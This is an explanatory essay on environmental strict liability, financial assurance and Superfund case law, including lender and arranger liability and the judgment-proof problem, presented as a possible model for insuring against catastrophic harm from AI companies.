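# Environmental Strict Liability and Financial Assurance as a Model for AI

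## Strict liability, bonds and firms that cannot pay

Governments use strict liability and financial assurance to try to make polluters, rather than their neighbours or taxpayers, pay for pollution. Under strict liability, a polluter must pay for the harm it caused, whether or not it was careless. Financial assurance, which some statutes call financial responsibility, is money or a third party's promise, arranged in advance, that will cover a firm's obligation if the firm does not pay. James Boyd's *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations* (2001), a study for the research institute Resources for the Future, lists the American operations that must arrange it: landfills, hazardous waste plants, ships carrying oil, offshore platforms, underground fuel tanks, wells, nuclear power stations and mines.

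These regimes now interest people who work on AI, because a company training the most capable models might one day cause more harm than it could pay for, and because regulators may struggle to write detailed safety rules for such a fast-changing technology. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) argues that compulsory insurance against catastrophic accidents could make such companies more careful, but only if lawmakers design the requirement well. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the answer.

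### Liability rules and permits

Suppose a paint maker and a plating shop send drums of solvent to the same dump. The drums leak, and the cleanup costs $10 million. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have, so neither owes anything if both handled their drums as a reasonable firm would. Under strict liability, both owe money however careful they were. If liability is also joint and several, each responsible party may have to pay the whole bill and then recover the others' shares from them. If the paint maker sent nine-tenths of the drums but went out of business years ago, the plating shop owes the full $10 million and has only a claim against the defunct company for the other $9 million.

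Superfund, the 1980 federal law on hazardous waste sites, has both features. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, explains on its page *Superfund Liability* that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it followed industry standards, and that any one party may have to pay for the entire cleanup when nobody can separate the harm each did. Superfund liability is also retroactive, meaning that it covers acts done before Congress passed the law. Retroactive liability can raise money for cleanups but, as Boyd points out, it cannot deter conduct that nobody knew they would have to pay for.

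Negligence is the usual rule in accident law, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. In a simple model in *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), both rules lead a firm with enough money to take the right amount of care, but they have different effects on how much of the activity it does. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when it decides how much to produce. Under strict liability, it pays for them all. Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they have to observe the harm but do not have to work out the proper precautions.

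Under either rule, liability is an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell reports estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Ordinary insurance would compensate victims for less, so the case for liability has to rest largely on the harm it prevents.

With a permit, the regulator sets conditions before the firm starts and can punish a breach even if nobody has been harmed. A liability rule lets the firm choose its own precautions and makes it liable for any harm that results. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) gives four factors that should decide between them: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Permits work better where firms are poor or hard to catch, but under a permit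 alone, a firm that obeys every condition pays nothing for the harm that remains. Shavell argues in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally better than relying on one.

Financial assurance falls between the two. A firm must provide it before starting work, to make sure that somebody can pay the bill afterwards.

### The judgment-proof problem

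Economists and lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it owes, or may owe, more in damages than its assets and insurance can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis. Its main point is that a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets, because the firm cannot lose more than it has.

Suppose a plant has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would do $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $3 million a year would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The precaution is worth buying because it would save 0.5 percent of $1 billion, or $5 million a year in expected harm. But if the plant's owner is a firm with $100 million in assets, the accident would cost the firm only $100 million. The precaution would then save it just $0.5 million a year, so it will not spend the $3 million. Only a firm with more than $600 million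 to lose would buy the precaution on these grounds, since 0.5 percent of $600 million is $3 million.

Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident given that care, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The socially best level of care minimises *x* + *p(x)h*. The firm instead minimises *x* + *p(x)* min(*y*, *h*), because it cannot pay more than *y*. When *y* is well below *h*, the firm takes too little care, and the fewer assets it has, the less care it takes.

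The firm also has too strong an incentive to run the plant at all. Without the precaution, its own expected loss is $1 million a year, so the owners will keep the plant open if it earns $4 million a year. But even with the precaution, the plant would cost society $8 million a year ($3 million for the precaution and $5 million in expected harm).

Shavell shows that the loss of care is smaller under a negligence rule. A firm that takes proper care escapes liability, so in the example spending the $3 million frees it from the whole 1 percent risk of liability, not just half of it. The precaution becomes worth buying at assets of $300 million instead of $600 million. This result is awkward for environmental law because strict liability, which makes polluters pay without proof of fault, depends more than negligence does on their being able to pay.

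Voluntary insurance will not solve the problem either. If the firm has $100 million and buys $1 billion of cover, nine-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. A firm that is indifferent to risk will therefore buy no insurance, and even a cautious one may choose not to.

Boyd cites an EPA study of 40 medium-sized companies that ran municipal waste sites, of which 37 had estimated assurance obligations larger than their net worth. A firm can also make compensation harder to collect by keeping little capital, or by selling its assets and dissolving before the damage appears, which may take decades with buried waste. Boyd describes research by Ringleb and Wiggins that attributes a 20 percent rise in the number of small American corporations between 1967 and 1980 to the avoidance of liability. Comparing two years cannot easily rule out other causes, but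 the theory does predict an increase.

The argument applies mainly to harm done to strangers. If the victims are the firm's own customers and understand the danger, they will pay less for a risky product, which gives the firm a reason to be careful regardless of its assets.

### How a price restores the incentive, and how it fails

Suppose the law now requires the firm with $100 million to carry $1 billion of insurance. Leaving aside its own costs, an insurer that can check whether the plant has taken the precaution will charge about $5 million a year if it has and $10 million if it has not. The precaution costs $3 million and lowers the premium by $5 million, so the firm takes it. The owners of a plant earning $4 million will close it, as they should, because even the lower premium exceeds its earnings.

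If the insurer cannot observe whether the firm takes the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the precaution saves the firm nothing. Requiring insurance can therefore remove care that firms would otherwise take. An uninsured firm with $700 million would buy the precaution, which saves it $3.5 million a year, but with full cover at a flat premium it has no reason to keep paying for it. Shavell proves more generally that compulsory full insurance leads to efficient care if insurers can observe care, and to no care if they cannot. A flat premium still discourages firms from running plants that are not worth their risk, provided that it is high enough on average to cover the losses.

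A legislature could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares the two policies. An asset minimum does not make firms less careful, but it excludes firms that could pay for the harm they cause on average but not for the worst case. The best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement when insurers can observe how much care firms take, but either may be better when insurers cannot.

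So much depends on what insurers do. Trout lists their tools: deductibles that leave part of the loss with the firm, individual pricing, inspections, safety conditions, and refusal to cover or to pay. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules among small oil and gas drillers in Texas fell after a 2001 insurance requirement took effect. But Trout also reports cases of insurers underpricing risk to win business, or teaching clients to comply only on paper and hide information.

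A surety bond is a surety company's promise to pay a regulator up to a fixed sum if the firm defaults, after which the surety seeks repayment from the firm. Sources disagree about what determines the premium. According to *Reclamation Bonds*, a guide by the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE), it is a percentage of the bond amount and does not depend on the risk of a claim. Natalie Tawil (2003), in *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands*, a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, says it reflects the surety's view of both financial and environmental risk. Boyd says it depends mainly on bankruptcy risk.

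If the price of a bond barely varies, most of the pressure on firms to be careful has to come from elsewhere. The surety checks an applicant's credit, experience and net worth, and can reject the applicant or demand collateral. Collateral puts the firm's own money at risk, so a firm that gets a bond without pledging any may have little reason to be more careful than the surety requires.

### Certain costs and possible accidents

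How much a flat price matters depends on what the assurance covers. Boyd distinguishes two uses, with a landfill as the example. The operator will have to cap, replant and monitor the site. These costs are certain, so the regulator needs a guarantee of the work rather than insurance, and firms usually provide one with a bond. The landfill might also poison the groundwater or make the neighbours ill. Firms usually cover these uncertain harms with an insurance policy, and a price that varies with the risk can change how the operator behaves.

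Federal hazardous waste rules treat the two separately. Under EPA's *Financial Assurance Requirements for Hazardous Waste Treatment, Storage and Disposal Facilities*, an operator must estimate the cost of hiring someone else to close the site, adjust the estimate each year for inflation, and secure that sum. It must also have coverage for injury and property damage to others of at least $1 million for each sudden accident, such as a fire, and, for landfills and other land-based units, at least $3 million for each gradual leak. These coverage amounts are fixed minimums, unlike the closure estimate, which is based on the site itself. A $1 million requirement would barely change the calculation for the firm in the example.

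### The instruments

Firms can usually choose among several forms of assurance, or combine them. The forms differ mainly in who bears the loss when the firm fails.

| Instrument | How it works | Who bears the loss if the firm fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cash or trust fund | The firm sets money aside in an account reserved for the obligation | The firm, as far as it has paid in; the public for the rest |
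| Letter of credit | A bank promises to pay the regulator on demand and then claims the money back from the firm | The bank, less any collateral it holds |
| Surety bond | A surety company pays up to a fixed sum, or does the work, and then claims against the firm | The surety up to that sum; the public above it |
| Insurance policy | An insurer pays covered claims, whether or not the firm is solvent | The insurer up to the policy limit; victims or the public for excluded claims and any excess |
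| Parent guarantee | A parent or related company promises to pay | The parent, if it is still solvent; otherwise the public |
| Self-bond | The firm passes a test of financial strength and gives its own promise | The public, for whatever it cannot recover in bankruptcy |
| Industry pool | Member firms pay fees into a common fund | The other members; the public if the fund runs short |

The terms of the contract can matter as much as its type. Many insurers prefer "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims reported while the policy is in force and so offer poor protection against a leak that surfaces twenty years later. An "occurrence" policy would pay for that leak if its cause fell within the policy period. Under the hazardous waste rules, an insurer may also cancel if the operator stops paying premiums, as a failing company is likely to do. A coal mine's surety bond stays in force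 even if the operator stops paying premiums or goes bankrupt.

Tawil found that surety bonds for land restoration cost between 0.37 and 3.5 percent of their face value a year in the 1980s and 1990s. A cash deposit costs a firm the difference between the interest it pays to borrow the money and the interest the deposit earns, which tends to be more than the cost of a surety bond. A self-bond or a parent guarantee costs far less, because nobody sets any money aside. To qualify for a self-bond, a coal company needs a net worth of at least $10 million and $20 million of fixed assets in the United States, and must meet certain financial ratios or hold an "A" credit rating.

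Self-bonds and pools are cheaper for firms but less secure. A bank or surety company that guarantees a firm's obligations can lose its own money, so it monitors the firm. With a self-bond, the regulator must do the monitoring, and Boyd remarks that auditing company finances is not a traditional strength of environmental agencies. If the firm fails, the agency has to compete with other creditors for what is left. Tawil notes that pool fees generally cover the default of some members but not all, so a slump that ruins many mines at once can empty the fund when the most sites need it.

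## Superfund: who must pay for old pollution

In the 1940s and early 1950s the Hooker Chemical Company buried thousands of tons of chemical waste in a disused canal at Niagara Falls, New York. It then sold the land to the school board for a dollar, and a school and houses went up around the dump. In 1978, after chemicals seeped into basements, the state began moving families out of the neighbourhood, called Love Canal. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. EPA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, blamed the dumping for birth defects and miscarriages and named Love Canal among the disasters that led Congress to pass Superfund in 1980. The law's formal name is the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, or CERCLA.

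Under CERCLA, EPA can order a responsible party to clean up a contaminated site, or it can clean up the site itself with public money and then sue the responsible parties for the cost. Urgent work, such as removing leaking drums, can happen at any contaminated site, but long cleanups generally happen only at sites on the National Priorities List, the list of the most dangerous sites in the country.

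### The four classes of responsible party

Superfund makes four classes of parties liable for a leaking landfill. The first is the current owner and operator, even if they took over after dumping ended. The second is anyone who owned or ran the landfill when the waste was dumped. The third is the companies that arranged to have their waste taken there ("arrangers"), and the fourth is the transporters that carried it, if they chose the site. Cities, states and the federal government can also be liable, so a town that ran the landfill can owe money alongside the factories that used it. Courts and Congress have had to make separate rules for when a bank or a parent company counts as an owner or operator.

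Responsible parties owe the government's cleanup costs, the necessary costs of anyone else who cleaned up, the cost of certain health studies, and natural resource damages, which compensate the public for injured wildlife, water and land.

The defences are narrow. A party escapes liability if it can prove that the only cause of the pollution was an act of God, an act of war, or an unrelated third party whose actions it had taken due care to guard against. In 1986 Congress added some protection for buyers who had investigated a property before purchase and found no contamination. In 2002 it extended protection to some who buy land knowing it is contaminated, if they take reasonable care and cooperate with the cleanup.

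The 1980 liability section does not contain the words "strict", "retroactive" or "joint and several". Courts had to work out all three.

Strict liability was the easiest question to settle, because Congress had tied CERCLA to the standard in the Clean Water Act, which courts already treated as strict. In a 1986 case about Northeastern Pharmaceutical, a Missouri company, a federal appeals court held that the law applied retroactively to dumping done before 1980. Congress had described several of the liable parties in the past tense, and a law about abandoned dumps would have achieved little if it applied only to new ones.

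Joint and several liability was a harder question, because Congress had deleted an express reference to it shortly before the bill passed. Carl Rubin, a federal trial judge in Ohio, gave the leading answer in 1983 in *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp.* He concluded that Congress had left the matter to the ordinary law of accidents. Under that law, each party pays for its own part of the harm if there is a reasonable basis for dividing it, and otherwise each is liable for all of it. The defendant has to prove that the harm can be divided, which is difficult when the drums have rusted through and the records are gone. The appeals courts adopted this approach.

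### Arvin, California

Brown & Bryant, a pesticide distributor, opened on 3.8 acres in Arvin in 1960, and in 1975 expanded onto an adjoining 0.9 acres leased from two railroads. Tanks corroded, hoses leaked during deliveries, and workers rinsed out trucks on the ground. The whole site sloped towards a pond that was unlined until 1979, so the runoff soaked through to the groundwater. The dispute over who should pay for the cleanup ended in the U.S. Supreme Court with *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009), which is still the main authority on arranger liability and on how to divide costs.

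California began investigating in 1983, and EPA soon followed. Brown & Bryant did some cleanup work, but by 1989 it was insolvent and had closed, so the company most to blame could not pay. In 1991 EPA ordered the railroads, which owned part of the land, to do some of the work, which cost them more than $3 million. In 1992 they sued Brown & Bryant to recover some of that money.

In a contribution suit, where responsible parties sue one another, the judge divides the costs according to whatever factors seem fair. Meanwhile, EPA and the state were doing their own work at Arvin and had spent more than $8 million by 1998. They sued the railroads and Shell, which had sold Brown & Bryant some of the pesticides. The trial took six weeks in 1999, the judgment came four years later, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2009, twenty years after Brown & Bryant closed.

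Most of the bill was an orphan share, the part that belongs to parties who are insolvent, dissolved or unknown. Under joint and several liability, the solvent parties have to cover it. If the court instead divides the harm and charges each party only for its own part, the government has to pay the rest. How the court divided the harm at Arvin would therefore determine whether the solvent parties or the government paid Brown & Bryant's share.

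#### Why Shell owed nothing

Shell had never owned or run the site, so the case against it depended on whether it was an arranger. In the mid-1960s, Shell began requiring distributors to store its pesticide D-D, which had previously come in drums, in bulk tanks. Some D-D spilled as it was transferred from tanker trucks to Brown & Bryant's tank, and Shell knew about the spills. The appeals court held that a company arranges for disposal if spills are a foreseeable result of its deliveries.

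The Supreme Court disagreed, by eight votes to one. It read "arrange" in its ordinary sense, which implies acting for a purpose, so Shell would be liable only if it had intended some of the pesticide to end up on the ground. A firm that pays someone to take away its used solvent is clearly an arranger, and a firm that sells a useful new product is clearly not one just because the buyer later dumps it without the seller's knowledge. For cases in between, the Court said that knowledge of leaks can be evidence of intent but does not prove it by itself. Responsible parties are still strictly liable, but whether a company is a responsible party can now depend on its state of mind.

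The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. Shell had given its distributors safety manuals and discounts for better equipment, and had later required inspections. The appeals court counted Shell's advice and supervision towards its liability, while the Supreme Court took them as a sign that Shell wanted fewer spills. The Supreme Court's reading has a practical advantage, because suppliers might stop giving safety advice if it could make them liable.

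Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, though she called the question close. She pointed out that Shell had switched from drums to bulk deliveries because they were cheaper, and had specified the transfer equipment. Spills happened at every delivery for more than 20 years. On those facts Shell was well placed to prevent the leaks, but under the ruling it owed nothing for them under Superfund.

#### The railroads' 9 percent

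The trial judge had got little help with the arithmetic, since the railroads denied all responsibility and the government refused to accept that the harm could be divided. The judge used three figures:

- The railroads' parcel made up 19 percent of the site's area.
- Brown & Bryant had leased it for 13 years, or 45 percent of the time that it was in business.
- Only two of the three main chemicals had spilled on the parcel in amounts that needed cleaning up, and those two accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination that needed cleaning up on the whole site.

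Multiplying these gives 0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 = 0.056, which the judge rounded up to 6 percent. The judge then increased that figure by half to allow for error, making it 9 percent.

The appeals court thought this too crude. An acre that a firm uses for storage may pollute far less than an acre where it loads trucks, so area and time are poor measures of harm. The Supreme Court still accepted the result, mainly because the trial had shown that spills on the railroads' parcel caused no more than a tenth of the contamination. It admitted that the two-thirds figure had weaker support, but leaving out both that figure and the margin for error gives 0.19 × 0.45 = 0.086, or about 9 percent again, so any mistake in the figure did not affect the result.

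The two governments had spent $8 million by 1998, and 9 percent of that is about $720,000. The appeals court would have made the railroads and Shell liable for the full $8 million. The Supreme Court's decision left the public to cover more than $7 million of it.

Appeals courts have mostly not followed this example. If every court had, Superfund would have lost much of its power to make solvent companies pay for insolvent ones. In 2012 one appeals court refused to divide the harm from PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, in Wisconsin's Fox River, because the discharges linked to one company, NCR, would have required much the same cleanup on their own. Two years later the same court sent the question back to the trial judge. In 2013 another appeals court refused to divide the harm at a former fertiliser plant in Charleston, South Carolina, where later owners had moved contaminated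 soil around and nobody could measure how much harm that had done. A third refused in 2018 in the case of Teck, a Canadian smelting company that had discharged waste into the Columbia River. Few sites are as easy to divide as Arvin, which had one main polluter, a separate parcel and a lease of known length.

### Paying for what was legal at the time

Critics usually object that retroactive liability makes companies pay for conduct that was lawful at the time. A manufacturer that sent drums of waste to an ordinary dump in 1960 may have broken no rule, and it could not have raised its prices to cover a liability that did not yet exist. The cost may also fall on the wrong people, since many current shareholders will have bought their shares long after the dumping stopped.

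Defenders of the law answer that somebody has to pay for the cleanup, and that the companies that saved money through cheap disposal are more closely connected to the waste than taxpayers are. They see liability as closer to repaying a debt than to paying a fine.

This answer is fairly convincing when the one paying is a manufacturer that kept the savings and is still in business. It is weaker if competition forced the manufacturer to pass the savings on to its customers, and weaker still for someone who bought the land later. Joint and several liability weakens the answer further, because a company may have to repay what other companies saved.

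The same argument is now going on over PFAS, a large family of man-made chemicals used since the 1940s in cookware, rainproof clothing and firefighting foam. They take hundreds of years to break down, and studies have linked them to cancer and to developmental problems in children. In 2024 EPA listed two of the most common, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous substances under CERCLA. The list already had more than 800 entries, but those had come from other environmental laws. According to the law firm MG+M, in *DC Circuit Upholds EPA's PFOA and PFOS Hazardous Substance Designation*, this was the first time EPA had used its own power to add to the list.

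The listing matters because CERCLA also has a second, weaker category, "pollutants or contaminants", to which the two chemicals used to belong. EPA can clean up a pollutant that may pose an imminent and substantial danger, but it cannot recover the cost from the polluter, so the public pays. Once a chemical is a hazardous substance, EPA can order responsible parties to clean it up or sue them for its own cleanup costs. States and private parties that have paid for cleanups can also sue. The listing's direct effects are small, mainly a duty to report releases of more than a pound and some rules on land sales and shipping, but it exposes companies to claims over releases that happened decades before 2024.

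Seven trade associations challenged the listing. They argued, among other things, that EPA may list only a substance that will cause substantial danger when released. The D.C. Circuit rejected all their arguments on 18 August 2026, so the listing remains in force. The statute covers substances that "may" present such a danger, and the judges read this as requiring only a possibility. The Biden administration had made the rule, but the Trump administration chose to defend it (Borst 2026, *DC Circuit upholds EPA 'forever chemicals' Superfund rule*). The normal deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case fell in November 2026.

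The hardest cases involve passive receivers, such as water utilities and landfills, which took in PFAS that others had made and used. They did not profit from the chemicals, so the argument about repaying a debt hardly applies to them. EPA said in 2024 that it did not intend to pursue water utilities or public landfills, but this does not stop other parties from suing them. Westerling (2026), in the water-industry column *From The Editor*, notes that the ruling did not resolve the utilities' worries about liability. Utilities and other passive receivers are now seeking an exemption from Congress.

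### Effects on spills and on land

Retroactive liability can improve safety only by changing what companies expect, since it cannot deter what they have already done. A firm that has watched others pay for old dumps may take more care with a chemical that nobody regulates yet, in case a later Congress or EPA makes it pay too. The PFAS listing gives firms a reason to think this way, but only if they suspect a chemical is dangerous while they are still using it. The effect would also be very hard to measure.

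CERCLA also covers waste that firms have handled since 1980, and for that waste the threat of liability could deter careless disposal. But in 1980, the same year Congress passed CERCLA, EPA also issued its main rules under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, which required permits for hazardous waste sites and tracking of waste from factory to dump. In 1984 Congress restricted the burial of untreated hazardous waste. If companies dumped less in 1990 than in 1975, CERCLA or the other rules could be the reason, and comparing those two years would not show which.

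Comparing states avoids part of this problem, because the federal laws applied everywhere while the states passed their own cleanup laws at different times and on different terms. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable under these "mini-Superfund" laws, and by 1995, 40 did. The remaining states required proof of negligence. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used these differences to test whether strict liability makes spills less serious. They counted the people injured each year by chemical spills at industrial sites in every state and the District of Columbia from 1987 to 1995, an average of about 13 per state per year. They also accounted for each state's amount of industry, plant size and hazardous waste production.

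Alberini and Austin first found that states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. When they allowed for fixed differences between states, the gap shrank to about 40 percent.

One explanation is that states with bad spills are more likely to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin found that past spills and injuries did predict which states had it. When they replaced each state's actual law with the probability that a state like it would have strict liability, the result reversed, and strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries. Among states with strict liability, injuries fell slowly, by about 10 percent in the five years after adoption.

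This is some evidence of deterrence, but it calls for caution because the finding changes direction with the statistical model. The study's method works best if the factors used to predict a state's law have no other connection with its current injuries, so past injuries are a doubtful choice of predictor. States may also have tightened their inspections or permits when they changed their liability laws. The injury counts leave out long-term illness and slow leaks into groundwater, which are the main reasons for Superfund. Because the spill records begin in 1987, the study cannot measure the effect of the 1980 law itself.

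Its results on company size fit the judgment-proof problem. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of small manufacturing plants was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of large plants made no difference. Under negligence the pattern was the opposite, and a 1 percent increase in the number of large plants was associated with 1.73 percent more injuries. Alberini and Austin suspected that large firms had responded to strict liability by passing their riskiest work to small ones.

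One well-known example is older than Superfund. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two former Allied employees. EPA later fined that company $3.8 million for the pollution that followed, when the company was worth $32.

A revised version of the paper, Austin and Alberini (2001), softened this part of the argument. It still found that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe, and that small firms may have specialised in riskier work. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to the law. That fits a shift of dangerous work to existing small companies better than the creation of new ones to avoid liability.

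Joint and several liability can discourage the sale of old industrial land. Suppose a cleanup costs $10 million and the government has an even chance of winning against any one defendant. Against a single owner, it would recover $5 million on average. If the owner sells the land, the government can sue both the seller and the buyer, and either one can be made to pay the full amount if it loses. Provided that the two verdicts are independent, the government has a three-in-four chance of winning at least one, which raises the expected bill to $7.5 million. The sale therefore costs the buyer and seller an expected $2.5 million between them. If each defendant could owe only half, the expected total would stay at $5 million.

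In *An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases*, Chang and Sigman tested this reasoning on the outcomes of federal cases. They found that joint and several liability substantially increases what the government recovers, and concluded that it may act as a significant tax on selling contaminated land.

In principle, the price of the land could fall enough to offset the risk, so that somebody would still buy it. Sigman (2010), in *Environmental Liability and Redevelopment of Old Industrial Land*, tested this by comparing industrial land prices and vacancy rates in American cities under different state liability rules. In central cities, joint and several liability lowered prices but also raised vacancy rates. Sellers absorbed some of the expected cost, but prices did not fall enough to keep all the land in use.

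## Lenders, parent companies and spin-offs: reaching past the polluter

When a polluter cannot pay for a cleanup, somebody richer has often profited from its business, such as the bank that lent to it or the parent company that owned it. Making lenders and parent companies pay too can raise more money and give them a reason to watch the polluter closely. But they may respond by avoiding involvement with the polluter, and a company that expects a large bill can move its valuable assets elsewhere first.

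### The secured-creditor exemption

A secured creditor is a lender with a claim on the borrower's property, such as a mortgage on a factory. In some states, including Georgia, the loan papers can give the lender legal title until the borrower repays. Superfund, the 1980 law, makes owners liable, so Congress included an exemption for lenders that hold evidence of ownership mainly to secure a loan, "without participating in the management" of the facility.

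The law did not specify how closely a lender could supervise a borrower before it was participating in management, or what happened if the lender foreclosed and became the outright owner. In 1985 a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania let lenders take part in a borrower's financial decisions as long as they kept out of production and waste disposal. The next year, a judge in Maryland ruled against a bank that had foreclosed on a contaminated property and kept it for four years. The bank had to pay more than $500,000 in cleanup and court costs, according to the Chicago Fed's *Lender Liability Under Environmental Law* (1991).

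The case that alarmed lenders involved Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth printer in Swainsboro, Georgia. In 1976 a finance company, Fleet Factors, began advancing it money against its customers' unpaid bills and took the plant and equipment as security. The printer filed for bankruptcy in 1979 and stopped work in 1981. In 1982 Fleet hired one contractor to auction the machinery and let another remove what had not sold. When EPA inspected the plant in January 1984, it found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. The cleanup cost nearly $400,000, and the government sued the printer's two owners and Fleet.

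In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp.* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the case against Fleet could go to trial. The government argued that a lender should lose its protection if it took any part in management, and Fleet argued that only involvement in day-to-day operations should count. The court chose a test in between. A lender would be liable if it took part in financial management "to a degree indicating a capacity to influence" the borrower's treatment of hazardous waste, even if it had made no decisions about the waste.

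The judges expected this liability to make lenders more vigilant. A bank that might have to pay for a cleanup would check a borrower's waste systems before lending, charge more if they were poor, and insist on improvements later. But if influence creates liability, a lender can protect itself by avoiding influence over the borrower. The court said that lenders could still monitor their borrowers, but it did not make clear when monitoring would amount to a capacity to influence them.

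John Fogarty, an EPA lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thought that lenders had misread the decision. In *The Legal Case Against Lender Liability*, Fogarty (1991) pointed out that the test applied only to a lender that had actually taken part in management, so a lender that had power over a borrower but never used it was safe. He was right about the wording, but this would not have reassured a bank with a failing borrower. Such a bank often has to step in to rescue its loan, and its liability would then depend on what it could have done about the waste.

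Fleet eventually lost at trial because of what its two contractors had done at the site, not because of its capacity to influence anything. After the plant closed, Fleet had also approved shipments and prices and paid the remaining workers. In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp.* (1993), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia treated these actions as normal for a lender trying to get its money back. The judge found Fleet liable even under a new EPA rule that protected lenders much more than the appeals court's test did.

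### The effect on credit

Banks told Congress that fear of liability was cutting off loans, especially to small businesses such as petrol stations and dry cleaners. Healy, in *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability*, reported early results from an American Bankers Association survey. Of the 7,041 lenders that answered, 63 percent had rejected loan applications for fear of liability, and more than 275 had abandoned property instead of foreclosing on it. The association was lobbying for an exemption at the time, and the 63 percent figure does not distinguish banks that had refused one loan from banks that had refused hundreds.

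Environmental groups thought the banks were exaggerating the risk. *Dodging Toxic Liability* (Donahue 1991), an article in a magazine critical of the banks, cited EPA figures showing that only six of the country's more than 30,000 lenders had ever contributed to a Superfund cleanup. The risk to any one bank was therefore small, but the fear was not irrational, because EPA put the average cleanup at $25 million, which could be many times the loan.

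Better evidence comes from a survey of 1,322 small firms, summarised in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996). It suggests that credit became harder to find for some firms but remained available. More than one in ten of those that had applied for a loan said that environmental liability had made it harder to raise money. Firms with higher environmental risks were generally more likely to be refused by at least one lender, but not significantly less likely to get the full amount in the end. Manufacturers were an exception and had trouble raising the full sum. The survey could not show whether risky firms paid more for their loans, and some firms had not applied because they worried about liability.

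### The 1992 rule and the 1996 law

EPA tried to settle the question of lender liability with a rule in April 1992. Under the rule, lenders could inspect a plant, require it to obey environmental law and renegotiate a failing loan without becoming liable. They could even foreclose, as long as they then tried to sell the property.

Michigan and the Chemical Manufacturers Association challenged the rule because they wanted to keep the right to sue lenders for cleanup costs. The D.C. Circuit ruled in their favor in *Kelley v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994). It held that Congress had left judges to decide who was liable, and that EPA, as one of many possible plaintiffs, could not decide it for everyone else. EPA continued to follow the rule in its own enforcement, but other plaintiffs did not have to.

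Congress gave lenders most of what they wanted in September 1996, through an amendment to a spending bill. Under the amendment, a lender does not participate in management merely by having the capacity to influence a facility. Before foreclosure, it loses its protection only if it takes control of environmental compliance or runs the facility much as a manager would. It may inspect the site, write environmental conditions into the loan and demand a cleanup. If it forecloses, it must sell or re-lease the property as soon as is commercially reasonable.

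Buzbee (1996), in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*, expected the change to make banks less watchful. Their investigations had discouraged pollution in a way EPA could not have managed with its own staff. Banks still had some reason to investigate, because contaminated land makes poor collateral and a borrower with a large cleanup bill may default. But that reason is weak if the loan is short or the borrower has plenty of other assets. Buzbee also thought that investors in risky companies would now prefer lending to buying shares, since shareholders had no exemption.

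### Can lender liability make borrowers less careful?

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) shows that making a lender liable can make its borrowers less safe. The economist Rohan Pitchford models a judgment-proof firm whose lender has to recover the cost of its own liability from the firm. The judges in *Fleet Factors* had assumed that lender liability would make borrowers safer.

Suppose a plant's owner will keep $40 million after repaying a loan if there is no accident, and nothing if there is one. A $1.8 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 percent. That reduction is worth $2 million to the owner (5 percent of $40 million), so the owner pays for the precaution.

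If the lender becomes liable for the $100 million of harm that an accident would cause, it has to charge for this risk. It can collect only if there is no accident, because an accident would leave the owner with nothing. Even if the lender trusts the owner to take the precaution, it must add about $5 million to the repayment. The owner would then keep about $35 million, which makes the precaution worth slightly less than $1.75 million, so the owner stops paying for it. A lender that foresees this will add about $11 million instead, which leaves the owner with even less to lose.

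Pitchford concluded that the best policy was to make lenders liable for only part of the harm, or to require owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money.

*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021) sets out three assumptions behind the result: the loan contract cannot specify how careful the borrower must be, any accident bankrupts the borrower, and lenders compete for business. Other economists showed that the result can reverse without these assumptions. A lender with little competition makes a profit on the loan, and can give up some of it to reward a borrower that avoids accidents. Lewis and Sappington (2001) argued that a lender can also penalise small spills, if it can see them and the same precautions prevent large ones. In a reply, Pitchford (2001) accepted that lenders' bargaining power weakens the perverse effect.

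Borrowers and lenders can also avoid lender liability. A large firm can sell bonds to thousands of investors who are too scattered to sue. Small firms that reported trouble with banks in the SBA survey used more leasing, supplier credit and venture capital. A lender can make risky loans through a company with few assets, which only moves the judgment-proof problem from the borrower to the lender.

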